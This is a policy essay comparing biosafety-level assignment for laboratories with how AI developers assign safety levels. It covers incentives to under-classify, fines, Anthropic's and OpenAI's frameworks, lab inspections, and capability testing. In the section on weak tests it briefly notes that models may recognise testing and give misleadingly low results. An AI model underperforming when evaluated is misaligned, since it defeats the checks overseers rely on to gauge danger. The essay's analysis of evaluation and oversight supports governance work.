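Disputes over disclosure are the easiest to settle because an official can check whether a report exists. The report may still be poor, but critics can then explain what is wrong with it.

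Courts and regulators often settle compliance disputes. To decide the Codex case, they would read the framework as it stood in February and determine whether it required autonomy as well as cyber ability, and which safeguards OpenAI had switched on. They would not need to know much about AI unless the decision depended on how autonomous the model was. But a company that lost could write a looser framework and follow it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the California law sets a low minimum standard because it lets a developer adopt "a voluntary safety plan" of its choice.

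Disputes over wording are harder to resolve, because a court can only interpret Anthropic's definition of CB-2. Writing a better one would take a body with authority over every developer's thresholds. As a smaller reform, each company could freeze its definitions once it starts testing a model and apply any change only to the next model. Anthropic could adopt this rule immediately, and it would have prevented the suspicion about the May revision had it been in place then.

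An outside panel could also examine the unpublished evidence on Mythos 5 or on the pace of research. Its members might well disagree, as competent biosafety committees do, but the decision would rest with people who have no stake in the release. The panel would still need to know what to assume when the evidence is unclear, because that assumption mattered more than any test result for both GPT-5.3-Codex and Mythos 5.

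## Incentives to choose too low a level

When the evidence about a virus or an AI model is unclear, whoever assigns the safety level has to make an assumption, and the lower level usually costs less to meet. A simple model of this choice shows when a laboratory or company that cared only about its own costs would be tempted to pick the lower level. Most are not that selfish, but the result shows how much self-classification depends on their goodwill.

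### When too low a level pays

Suppose a lower level saves the decider an amount *C*. Someone detects the under-classification with probability *d*, and the penalty is then *F*. The lower level also adds a probability *a* of a serious accident, which would cost everyone together *L*. The decider bears only a share *s* of that loss. A selfish decider gains from under-classification whenever

*C* > *dF* + *saL*

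The lower level benefits society as a whole only if the saving, *C*, is greater than the entire expected loss, *aL*. In that case, the rule is probably too strict. The decider has an incentive to choose too low a level when the saving is smaller than the entire expected loss but larger than what the decider expects to pay.

For example, a university might save $200,000 by running a project at BSL-2 when the rules call for BSL-3 (the numbers here are illustrative). The lower level adds a one in a thousand chance of an outbreak that would cost $1 billion, so the expected loss is $1 million. If the university bears 1% of that, its share is $10,000. A 10% chance of being caught and losing $500,000 in grants adds $50,000 to its expected costs. The university's expected net gain is therefore $140,000, while the expected loss to everyone else is $990,000.

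Better inspection would remove the incentive to choose too low a level if it raised the chance of detection to 38%. A penalty of $1.9 million would also remove it at the original detection rate. NIH could impose a larger loss than that on a large university by withholding its funds for research with altered genetic material.

Most of the loss falls on people outside the laboratory or AI developer, because infections and cyberattacks spread. A virus may infect laboratory staff first, then their families and neighbours, and then people who have never heard of the laboratory. Those people can recover money only if they prove where the outbreak began, which nobody has managed to do for COVID-19. The victims of an AI-assisted attack could be anywhere, and a court might blame the attacker instead of the developer.

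A decider also cannot pay more than it owns. Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its first public share sale. That would cover a $1 billion accident many times over, but only 13% of a $1 trillion one. The decider therefore bears the smallest share of the losses from the worst accidents.

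### What the fines amount to

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate scales recent revenue to a full year, so it can be far above what a growing company has earned. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at about $35 billion for the year to September 2026 and $4.6 billion for 2025.

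California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover. To see whether such fines would deter Anthropic, suppose that a higher safety level's restrictions on a model would cost the company 1% of one month's revenue, or about $68 million. This figure is invented, and the comparison leaves out accident losses.

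| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it at the current run rate | Chance of detection needed to outweigh the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 6.5 minutes | Not enough even if detection is certain |
| EU, on 2025 revenue | $138 million | 15 hours | 49% |
| EU, on revenue for the year to September 2026 | $1.05 billion | 4.7 days | 6% |
| EU, on the current run rate | $2.4 billion | 11 days | 3% |

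California would have to find 68 separate violations to cancel the saving. The EU fine could be a serious deterrent, depending on which year's turnover is used to calculate it. If it is the previous year's, a company growing as fast as Anthropic would face a fine based on a much smaller turnover than its current one.

California's legislators amended the bill to cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier California bill would have set penalties at up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law that passed defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text published by ETO AGORA. The maximum fine is a thousandth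 of that financial threshold.

Many kinds of under-classification would not lead to a fine, because California lets each developer set its own thresholds. The law also exempts false or misleading statements if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects honest mistakes, but it also means that a developer has little to fear from making a borderline judgement in its own favour.

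### Cheaper laboratories

How much harder it is to do an experiment at BSL-3 than at BSL-2 depends on whether the institution already has a BSL-3 room. If a university has one, its researchers mainly have to wait to use it. Otherwise, the university has to build one or send the experiment elsewhere.

Some laboratories compromise by using BSL-3 practices in a BSL-2 room, which biologists often call "BSL-2 plus". NIH recommends this for some HIV work, so it is not necessarily an evasion. It gives workers much of the protection of BSL-3 without the building's engineering controls, which are the expensive part. A committee should therefore be more suspicious of BSL-2 plus for an airborne virus than for HIV, which does not spread through the air.

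Drafts of DEFUSE, a 2018 grant proposal, suggest that cost can influence the choice of safety level. American scientists and the Wuhan Institute of Virology asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund work on engineering SARS-related coronaviruses. According to U.S. Right to Know's *American scientists misled Pentagon on research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology*, an early draft placed the engineering and testing at BSL-2 and advertised this as "highly cost-effective". The Wuhan institute's use of BSL-2 later became controversial.

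Someone then changed "BSL-2" to "BSL-3". Ralph Baric, one of the American scientists, commented that American laboratories studied such viruses at BSL-3 and that their researchers would "likely freak out" if the Chinese laboratory grew them at BSL-2. The final proposal specified BSL-3 for experiments on bats and mice but apparently gave no level for experiments in cells.

Peter Daszak of EcoHealth Alliance has said the engineering would have taken place in North Carolina, and that none of it happened because DARPA rejected the proposal. But in a comment on the draft, he had told colleagues that much of the testing could be done in Wuhan once they had the money. U.S. Right to Know concludes that the scientists hid their plans to save money. The edit could also mean that they had decided to use BSL-3 after all.

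On either reading, whoever wrote the draft expected a low level to appeal to a funder. Grant applicants compete partly on price, and a team that plans for BSL-2 can offer more experiments for the same money than one that plans for BSL-3. A funder that compares the two bids without checking the levels will reward the first team, even if everyone is honest. Baric's comment also shows that scientists worry about their peers' opinions, but his peers could not object to a draft they had not seen.

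### Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. A pause would have been far more expensive than any safeguard. Anthropic has fixed commitments for computing capacity, while most of its income depends on how much customers use its models, so a long delay would cut its revenue much more than its costs.

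GovAI reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge partly because it gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause. Companies rarely acknowledge that their own safety policies gave them a reason to assign too low a level, though this does not prove that Anthropic ever did so.

Anthropic also found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before larger studies could be finished. Anthropic says it therefore added the relevant safeguards as a precaution.

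Anthropic says it could implement the ASL-3 safeguards this precaution required at reasonable cost, but it doubts that it could do the same at higher levels. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable hostile states is "currently not possible". Developers are therefore likely to be most tempted to assign too low a level when a model belongs at one of the highest levels, where a mistake would also do the most harm.

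Anthropic lowered the temptation to choose too low a level by reducing the consequences of crossing a threshold, rather than by letting someone else decide when a model had crossed one. This makes an honest declaration easier, but the declaration gives the public less protection. Some temptation remained, as in the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.

GovAI thinks it was better for Anthropic to drop the pledge openly than to keep one it would not have honoured, although it also expects the change to make the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely. The argument for dropping the pledge is convincing if Anthropic would never have paused. If there was a reasonable chance that it would have, the public lost something valuable, because a pause by a leading company would have been strong evidence of serious danger.

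Critics also disagree with Anthropic about what it had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. One critic replied on the LessWrong forum that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky's reading of the text is fair, but a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive does little to change the company's incentives.

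### Permission to follow a rival down

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI has a similar clause.

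These clauses respond to competitive pressure to drop safeguards. Suppose two companies can each spend $100 million on a safeguard, and a company that uses it alone also loses $300 million in sales to the other. If both use it, each is $100 million worse off than if neither did. If only one uses it, that company loses $400 million and its rival gains $300 million. Each company therefore makes $400 million more without the safeguard, whatever the other does.

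A clause that lets a company match its rival removes the risk of that $400 million loss. A company that wants to be safe can then start with the safeguard and drop it only if the rival does. But both companies would still be $100 million richer if neither used it, so the clause helps only if they care enough about safety to give up that money.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reverses the company's earlier approach of starting with strong safeguards and relaxing them if rivals were careless. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models as needed if it has "clear evidence" that no rival will soon have a comparable model. It promises the same if it has "strong evidence" that every rival that will soon have one can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. In that second case, Anthropic must also match those rivals' protections.

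Anthropic's duty to delay applies only if it can tell how careful its rivals are, even though it has often been cautious when unsure of its own models' abilities. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to decide, and some rivals publish very little about their safeguards. It could therefore avoid a delay because a rival kept its safeguards secret, when it would have had to delay if the rival had disclosed them.

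Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause when no rule requires it, but investors should probably not expect it to pause alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the share sale filing that the company wants any slowdown to apply across the industry.

### Tests that do not try very hard

A developer can also get a low safety level by testing the model with too little effort, without changing a threshold or breaking a promise.

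Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts, and the developer will raise the safety level if the success rate reaches 50%. With one attempt per task, the model falls short of that threshold. With ten independent attempts, it will succeed at least once 65% of the time, so it passes the threshold if the tester can recognize a successful attempt. An attacker would make more than one attempt.

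Anthropic made an error of this kind in its early evaluations. In October 2024 it disclosed that some had not used basic techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step or "best-of-N", in which testers keep the best of several attempts. It judged it unlikely that these evaluations had substantially underestimated the models' abilities, and it began to track such gaps. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late to improve how it drew out a model's abilities, and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

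This looks like honest error, since Anthropic found and published the problem, and a company seeking a low score would be unlikely to miss a deadline in order to test more thoroughly. But weak elicitation would appeal to a less honest company because it saves staff time and outsiders cannot easily detect that a test was never run. The testers may not realize that their tests are too weak if managers give them too little time.

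Pressure on budgets makes this more likely. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that safety work was "resource-intensive", had unclear returns and competed with other uses of limited funds, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company also warned in the prospectus that models may recognize when they are being tested. Such a model could produce a misleadingly low result even if the developer tested it as thoroughly as possible.

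### Reasons to choose a higher level

Reputation could matter much more than fines. Anthropic sought a valuation of about $2 trillion, so a 1% fall would cost its shareholders $20 billion, roughly eight times the largest EU fine in the table. But investors would first have to learn that the company had chosen too low a level, and they might not care much unless that had led to an accident.

The companies also share a reputation to some extent. Anthropic warned in its filing, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that an incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation for the whole industry. Companies therefore have a reason to want their rivals to be careful. But sharing a reputation also weakens each company's own incentive to be careful, because its rivals would bear part of the damage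 if it caused an incident.

Developers can be sued over harm caused by their models, a risk that Anthropic also disclosed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They may have to pay to correct their mistakes too. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in the filing that abilities discovered after release could force Anthropic to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". The developer bears this loss, unlike most losses from accidents, so even a selfish company has some reason to test properly before release.

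Employees may also object to a level that is too low. California's law lets whistleblowers sue employers who retaliate, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains, but legislators removed contractors from its protection. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in early 2026 and now lets staff ask informally whether something breaches the policy. Many employees own shares, however, so speaking up may cost them money. Laboratory staff have a more direct reason to object, because they could be the first people infected.

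A high level can even help sell an AI model. Security companies want a model that finds software flaws, and they could tell from OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra that it was very good at this. A virologist gets no comparable commercial benefit from a BSL-4 classification. The benefit to AI developers may help explain why they sometimes choose the higher level when in doubt, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. This incentive is probably strongest when the safeguards are already in place and the developer can sell the model anyway, so it does little to prevent under-classification when a higher level would stop a release.

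### Dishonesty or honest error?

Anthropic makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the abilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Some safety levels will therefore be too low even if every developer is honest, so a single wrong level is weak evidence of a developer's motive.

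A pattern of errors is stronger evidence than a single error. Suppose independent experts reassessed a large sample of biosafety decisions and found ten clear mistakes. If honest committees were equally likely to set the level too high or too low, all ten mistakes would be too low in only about one in a thousand such samples. The same test would be unfair to AI developers, because imperfect testing usually makes a model look weaker than it is, so even honest mistakes would mostly be too low.

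Comparing how hard a company tests for different purposes would be more informative. If it gives a model many attempts and the best tools when measuring performance for an advertisement, but one attempt and poor tools when looking for dangerous abilities, lack of skill cannot explain the weaker test. Another warning sign would be a series of models that all fell just below the thresholds that trigger expensive safeguards, with no similar cluster below the thresholds that trigger cheap ones. Investigators would need to allow for real differences in difficulty between the thresholds, but they could do much of this work from test records without having to establish anyone's intent.

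Proof that someone deliberately chose too low a level would have to come from internal documents. The most useful would be dated drafts and messages showing what staff believed before they knew what a higher level would cost, and whether anyone later changed the level or the definition. The DEFUSE drafts include such evidence, but they do not establish whether the plan changed or only its description.

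Many cases will fall between dishonesty and error. A scientist who needs a result before a grant runs out may sincerely find the argument for BSL-2 more convincing than it is, and an executive facing a launch may do the same with the argument for assigning a borderline model to a lower level. Because neither decided to deceive anyone, there would be no incriminating message to find, and penalties for bad faith would not deter them. An assessor with no stake in the outcome could still correct the level.

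## Inspecting laboratory containment

In the United States, a laboratory's own institution does most of the checking that its rooms, equipment and staff meet its biosafety level. Federal biosafety inspectors visit regularly only if the laboratory holds a select agent.

### The laboratory's own checks

The people who work in a laboratory are usually the first to notice a problem. They are there every day and are the most likely to fall ill. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) comparison of several countries' approaches, quotes Canadian officials who gave this as their reason for leaving much of the responsibility with laboratory staff. Canadian inspectors mainly verify that the staff have identified their risks and dealt with them.

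The biosafety officer provides a second check through periodic inspections, which NIH makes part of the job. NIH also expects the officer to report significant problems and accidents to the biosafety committee and the institution. An officer can see whether staff wear the right equipment and whether a safety cabinet's certificate is out of date, but one with dozens of laboratories to inspect visits each only occasionally.

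American universities appoint their own biosafety officers. In the Netherlands, the regulator reviews officers' credentials and accredits them to oversee work with genetically modified organisms. Dutch officers usually start at the equivalent of BSL-1 or BSL-2 and need more experience before they can oversee higher levels.

Laboratories with select agents must also inspect themselves every year. Each names a "responsible official", an employee who answers to the government for the laboratory's compliance.

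### Testing a BSL-3 suite

A BSL-3 laboratory relies on its building as well as its staff, so engineers have to test the building. They first check the direction of the airflow. Fans keep the pressure inside lower than in the corridor, so that air flows in when someone opens the door. The BMBL also requires a design that prevents the flow from reversing if the system fails, and engineers have to simulate a failure to test this. During the same test, they can check that the alarms sound and that the gauge at the entrance is accurate.

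Some BSL-3 rooms pass their exhaust air through high-efficiency (HEPA) filters, which technicians test in place because air can leak around a filter as well as through it. Safety cabinets have their own filters and airflow, which need separate certification. The laboratory also has to show that its steam sterilizers, and any system that treats its liquid waste, kill the organisms they are meant to kill.

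The BMBL calls for the facility to be rechecked at least once a year. A fault that began at a random time and triggered no alarm would last about six months on average before the next annual test. Gauges and alarms can shorten this to minutes.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, in a version archived in 2020, lists containment failures that can lead to an immediate order to stop work, including a BSL-3 room without inward airflow, exhaust filters that fail certification when the agent requires them, a cabinet that may not contain the agent, and a broken sterilizer.

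These tests need the right specialists. In 2017 GAO found that the Department of Agriculture's half of the programme had asked a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems as well. The department hired a facilities specialist that August. With suitable training, two engineers who test the same filter should get the same result, but there is much less assurance that two teams testing the same AI model will.

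### Registration and federal inspection

A laboratory that wants to work with a select agent must tell the programme which agents it wants, who will have access to them, what the work is and which rooms it will use. The FBI checks the records of everyone who needs access. In 2024 the programme refused 18 people after these checks, and 8,902 people had approval at the end of the year. Inspectors then visit the site, and the programme issues a certificate only after the laboratory has met every requirement.

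The certificate normally lasts three years. The laboratory needs an amendment to add a room, an agent or a new line of research. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments in 2024. Approval can be slow. Two of the 15 new applications the programme considered that year dated from 2019, and staff at one laboratory told GAO they had lost a grant because the programme took more than a year to approve an amendment.

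Inspectors may enter a registered laboratory without notice. Under the policy GAO described in 2017, they do a full inspection before each renewal and at least one shorter "verification" inspection between renewals. They aim to visit BSL-4 laboratories every year. Verification inspections focus on the parts of a laboratory most likely to have problems, and the programme decided in 2017 to make them all unannounced. An inspection may take one or two people one day at a simple laboratory, but can take ten people two weeks at a large complex.

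The inspectors use checklists based on the select agent regulations, the BMBL and NIH's Guidelines. They examine the rooms, interview staff, and read safety plans, training records and inventories. When GAO asked laboratories about these visits in 2017, most considered them thorough and generally fair.

The main complaint was that inspectors spent too long on paperwork and counting vials. Some checked whether a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. Experts GAO consulted thought the counting did little to prevent theft, and laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003. All the serious incidents of the previous few years had been safety failures. British and Canadian inspectors do not count vials at every visit.

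Officials replied that the programme could not neglect security because Congress had created it in response to terrorism. They also admitted that checking a lock is much easier than checking whether people work safely. This difficulty tends to push inspectors towards whatever is easy to check.

GAO recommended that the programme identify the most dangerous laboratory activities and concentrate on them. By September 2020 the programme was scoring each laboratory on its size, its agents and its past violations, and using the scores to schedule inspections. The scores help the programme choose which laboratories to visit most often, but they are less help to inspectors in deciding what to look at during a visit.

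### Grades of findings and penalties

The programme sorts violations into three grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | An immediate threat to health or security, or a sign that the laboratory needs systemic improvement | A select agent in an unregistered room; staff who depart from the validated method for killing an agent |
| Moderate | A potential threat that is likely to affect safety or security if nobody corrects it | Staff who ignore the procedure for putting on protective equipment; no annual self-inspection |
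| Low | No immediate threat is likely, but the laboratory falls short of good practice | Inadequate warning signs; no annual emergency drill |

A laboratory must normally correct the violations within 30 days of the inspection report. If it has systemic problems, it can instead volunteer for a corrective action plan, with a longer timetable and regular progress reports. The programme may also visit more often.

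An immediate action order, used for more urgent dangers, can stop work in one room, with one agent or by one scientist. A suspension usually stops all select agent work at an institution, though the institution may still store its agents securely. The programme revokes a registration if an institution is unwilling or unable to follow the rules and presents a threat. It can also refer cases to federal investigators, who in 2017 could seek fines of up to $500,000 per violation from a laboratory and $250,000 from an individual. Suspected crimes go to the FBI.

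Suspension is probably a stronger threat than a fine for a large university. The university can pay a fine and carry on, but it cannot legally continue the research without its registration.

### How much the inspection record proves

At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered institutions. GAO and others often call these institutions laboratories, although one registration can cover several laboratories. The programme carried out 196 inspections that year, 141 of them mainly for verification and 24 mainly for renewal. Two institutions were on corrective action plans. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but it referred one institution for a possible fine over its inventory and records.

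The programme cites the small number of compliance issues as evidence that most institutions comply with the rules. That reasoning holds only if inspectors find most problems. In CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, a summary of an internal review from 2015, the agency acknowledged that it had limited enforcement options and settled most violations through negotiated plans. A low number of suspensions might therefore reflect good compliance, poor detection or a preference for negotiation.

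A year without suspensions is not unusual. From 2003 to 2016 the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations, or about 0.7 a year. If such cases occur independently at that rate, about half of all years will have none. The number of serious findings per inspection would be more useful, but the annual report for 2024 does not include it.

The reviewers at CDC also noted complaints that inspectors varied in their skills and methods. The programme could estimate how many violations inspectors miss by sending two teams to inspect the same laboratory independently. Suppose one team finds ten violations, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team has found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it is equally good at finding all other violations, its eight are 40% of the total, so there are about 20. Together the teams have found 14 and missed about six. The true number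 would be higher if some violations were hard for any inspector to see.

The figures for 2025 are less complete. In a summary, the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) reported 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them issued within its target of 30 business days. Every report in the previous three years had met the target. A 43-day lapse in federal funding caused all but one of the delays. The program still did much better than in 2016, when CDC issued about 27% of its reports late and one took 224 business days.

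The Federal Select Agent Program warns that the number of reports is not the number of inspections. Seven of the 164 reports covered inspections from 2024, and reports on 12 inspections from December 2025 were still to come. That suggests about 169 inspections in 2025, 14% fewer than the year before. In two inspections, inspectors found faults dangerous enough to require immediate action. Reporting speed is a poor measure of inspection quality, because an inspector who overlooks a problem can finish the report sooner.

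### Releases without illness

Laboratories must report any "release" of a select agent. CDC's reviewers disliked the term because it covered both a spill inside a safety cabinet and an escape of anthrax spores into the surrounding community. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases. None of the releases caused illness or spread to other people or the environment. The programme judged that 42 carried little or no risk of exposure. In the other 231, workers were exposed to an agent, for instance through a bite, a needle or faulty protective equipment.

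Most of the reports (190) came from laboratories not registered with the programme. These are often hospital or diagnostic laboratories, where staff may handle a patient's sample on an open bench before anyone knows what it contains. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after a release, so better inspection of registered laboratories would have protected few of those people.

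The absence of illness is somewhat reassuring. If each of the 231 exposures had carried a 1% chance of illness, a year with no cases would still occur about one time in ten. The result makes a much higher average risk unlikely, at least with prompt treatment. But it is weak evidence about the risk of an outbreak, because even a dangerous laboratory would go most years without an accident that could start one.

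### Failures that inspection did not prevent

Several well-known accidents came to light without the help of federal inspectors.

| Failure | Who discovered it | Could inspectors have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Army's Dugway laboratory shipped live anthrax for 12 years | The Defense Department | Yes, if they had examined whether the killing method worked |
| CDC staff potentially exposed colleagues to live anthrax in 2014 | Laboratory staff | Perhaps, by the same means |
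| CDC shipped a flu specimen contaminated with H5N1 bird flu in 2014 | The laboratory that received it | Probably not, since this was a handling error |
| Old smallpox vials lay in a storeroom on the NIH campus until 2014 | NIH | Not by inspecting only registered rooms |

Dugway Proving Ground in Utah was supposed to kill anthrax bacteria before sending them to other laboratories. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that some were alive. Dugway had sent live bacteria to nearly 200 laboratories worldwide, though nobody is known to have fallen ill. On the schedule the Government Accountability Office (GAO) described, a laboratory would receive about eight routine inspections in 12 years.

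More visits of the same kind would probably not have helped. A laboratory that believes it has killed a sample has no reason to treat it as a select agent, so counting vials of live agents would not reveal the mistake. The programme told GAO that it did not validate laboratories' procedures, because this was the laboratories' responsibility, so an inspector could have completed the whole checklist correctly without finding that Dugway's method did not work.

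The Army looked for a more specific cause, but its December 2015 investigation found too little evidence to identify a single point of failure, according to GAO. In January 2017, the government added requirements for validating such methods, and departing from a validated method now counts as a serious violation. Inspectors can therefore check whether a laboratory followed its validated method, but they still depend on the quality of the laboratory's validation.

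At CDC in 2014, staff also believed they had killed anthrax bacteria when some had survived, and colleagues handled the material with too little protection. The contaminated flu specimen was a different kind of mistake. Inspectors might have criticized how the laboratory separated its viruses, but they could have seen the contamination only if they had been there on the day it happened. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported that CDC stopped shipping high-hazard biological materials on 11 July while it reviewed its practices.

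Any system based on registration can miss material like the smallpox vials. Inspectors visit the rooms that an institution has declared, and nobody had declared these vials. Institutions can best find such material by searching their own freezers and storerooms.

This list makes inspection look worse than it is. When inspectors find a broken fan and the laboratory repairs it, the public seldom hears about it, because the programme usually sends the report only to the laboratory. An accident that inspectors missed is much more likely to reach the newspapers. The cases therefore cannot show how often inspection fails, but they show which kinds of failure it tends to miss. None of the four was a fault in the building, the part of containment that inspectors can test most directly.

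### Who inspects the inspectors' laboratories?

GAO's other major criticism in 2017 was that the programme was not independent of all the laboratories it oversees. The two agencies that run it, CDC and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), have their own laboratories that work with select agents. Several experts told GAO that an agency cannot independently regulate itself.

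The agencies had tried to solve this by inspecting each other. Under a 2012 agreement, APHIS was to lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and from March 2015 CDC was to lead inspections of all laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture. APHIS still led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories later that year because, its officials said, they had overlooked the change. Even when APHIS led an inspection at CDC, it sometimes relied on CDC's inspectors for their knowledge of human diseases.

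There were arguments for keeping the programme where it was. Inspectors could consult the agencies' scientists about unfamiliar equipment, and CDC's emergency staff helped the programme respond quickly to the Dugway shipments. Inspectors also generally worked in different divisions from the staff of the laboratories they inspected, so the two groups did not share a manager.

The record of penalties provides limited evidence of favouritism towards federal laboratories. One of the ten registrations suspended or revoked by 2016 belonged to a federal laboratory, which is close to what chance would produce, since about 13% of registered institutions are federal. The pattern of referrals is more troubling. The programme referred several laboratories to investigators for failing to kill an agent completely, but did not refer two such incidents from 2014 at laboratories belonging to the health department,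 of which CDC is a part. The department's Inspector General also does not fine federal laboratories, partly because the money would only move from one part of the government to another.

The agencies accepted all 11 of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since recorded each as implemented. In December 2017 the agencies adopted a joint procedure for inspecting each other's laboratories, and they now check before and after each inspection that the right agency leads it. APHIS gave the head of its part of the programme a formal line to the agency's leadership. An outside review in March 2019 made eight further recommendations on independence, and a senior official said an independent board would regularly assess the risks.

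These changes made the existing arrangement more reliable but left the programme inside the same two agencies. The new procedure is also narrower than the rule APHIS had broken, because it requires CDC to lead inspections only of laboratories that APHIS owns, not of every laboratory in the Department of Agriculture. One of the three inspections GAO criticized was at a laboratory owned by another agency in the department, so the new procedure would have allowed it.

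Britain's laboratory inspectors belong to the Health and Safety Executive, an independent government agency that runs no laboratories of the kind it inspects. The United States similarly created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 because the previous regulator of nuclear power also promoted the industry. A separate agency removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but without enough experts of its own, it will have to borrow them from the laboratories.

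### BSL-3 work outside the programme

Whether the programme covers a laboratory depends on the agents it holds, not on its biosafety level. A university can run a BSL-3 laboratory for years without a visit from the programme's inspectors if it holds no listed agents. Tuberculosis bacteria are not on the list, and neither was Boston University's hybrid coronavirus.

In 2024, 181 institutions had the programme's approval for BSL-3 work with select agents, but this is not a count of American BSL-3 laboratories. GAO found in 2009, in an earlier report also called *High-Containment Laboratories*, that no single agency was in charge of the growing number of these laboratories, so nobody was working out the total risk or how many the country could operate safely.

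Canada closed a similar gap after the SARS outbreak of 2003, when officials could not tell which laboratories had samples of the virus. It now licenses work with thousands of human pathogens, including those that need only BSL-2, and applies extra security rules to a small number. Inspecting every American laboratory this way would take many more inspectors. Canada limits the burden by inspecting the highest-level laboratories every year, aiming to visit BSL-3 laboratories every three years, and visiting BSL-2 laboratories only when the risk seems to justify it.

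Under the American rules, federal inspection can also end while a laboratory is still in use. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions withdrew from the programme. To withdraw, an institution must prove that it has destroyed or transferred its select agents. It may then keep using its BSL-3 rooms for unlisted pathogens without inspection by the programme.

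## Checking AI capability levels and safeguards

An assessor who checks an AI developer has to know exactly what the developer is claiming, because good evidence for one claim may be no use for another. The developer may claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards stop people from misusing such an ability, or that the company follows its stated practices. By contrast, an engineer can test the airflow in a BSL-3 room without knowing which virus is inside.

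In 2025, four developers acknowledged that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, so they had to rely on safeguards rather than on a claim that the models lacked those abilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged some of these safeguards adequate when active, but could not determine whether they were always active. Nobody can find that out by testing a model that the company has prepared for the test.

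| Claim | Useful evidence | Access the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Tests by skilled people who try hard to draw the ability out | A version without safeguards, its written reasoning, good tools, time and computing power |
| The safeguards stop misuse | Attacks on the complete system and on each layer of protection | The release version, versions with single layers switched off, and the company's rules on what to block |
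| The developer does what it says | Logs, records of changes, staff interviews and spot checks | The company's internal systems and its staff |

### Why a failed test proves little

A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so testers learn much more when the model succeeds than when it fails.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, rather than what customers could get them to do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, broke in on all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate below 78% would do that less than one time in twenty,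 so the result is strong evidence of a high success rate on this network.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than success is that it has one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results.

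Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. No human defenders watched the network, and one set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI calls the results a minimum, but that applies only to this network. A company with a good security team might still have stopped the attack.

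A model's score can also depend heavily on how testers connect it to the task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results released on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9%, at lower cost, when it could use OpenAI's own features for preserving its reasoning and condensing long conversations. These are the best scores for each set-up, and they come from different reasoning settings. With reasoning set to "high" in both, the gap was wider, with scores of 54.8% and 99.9%.

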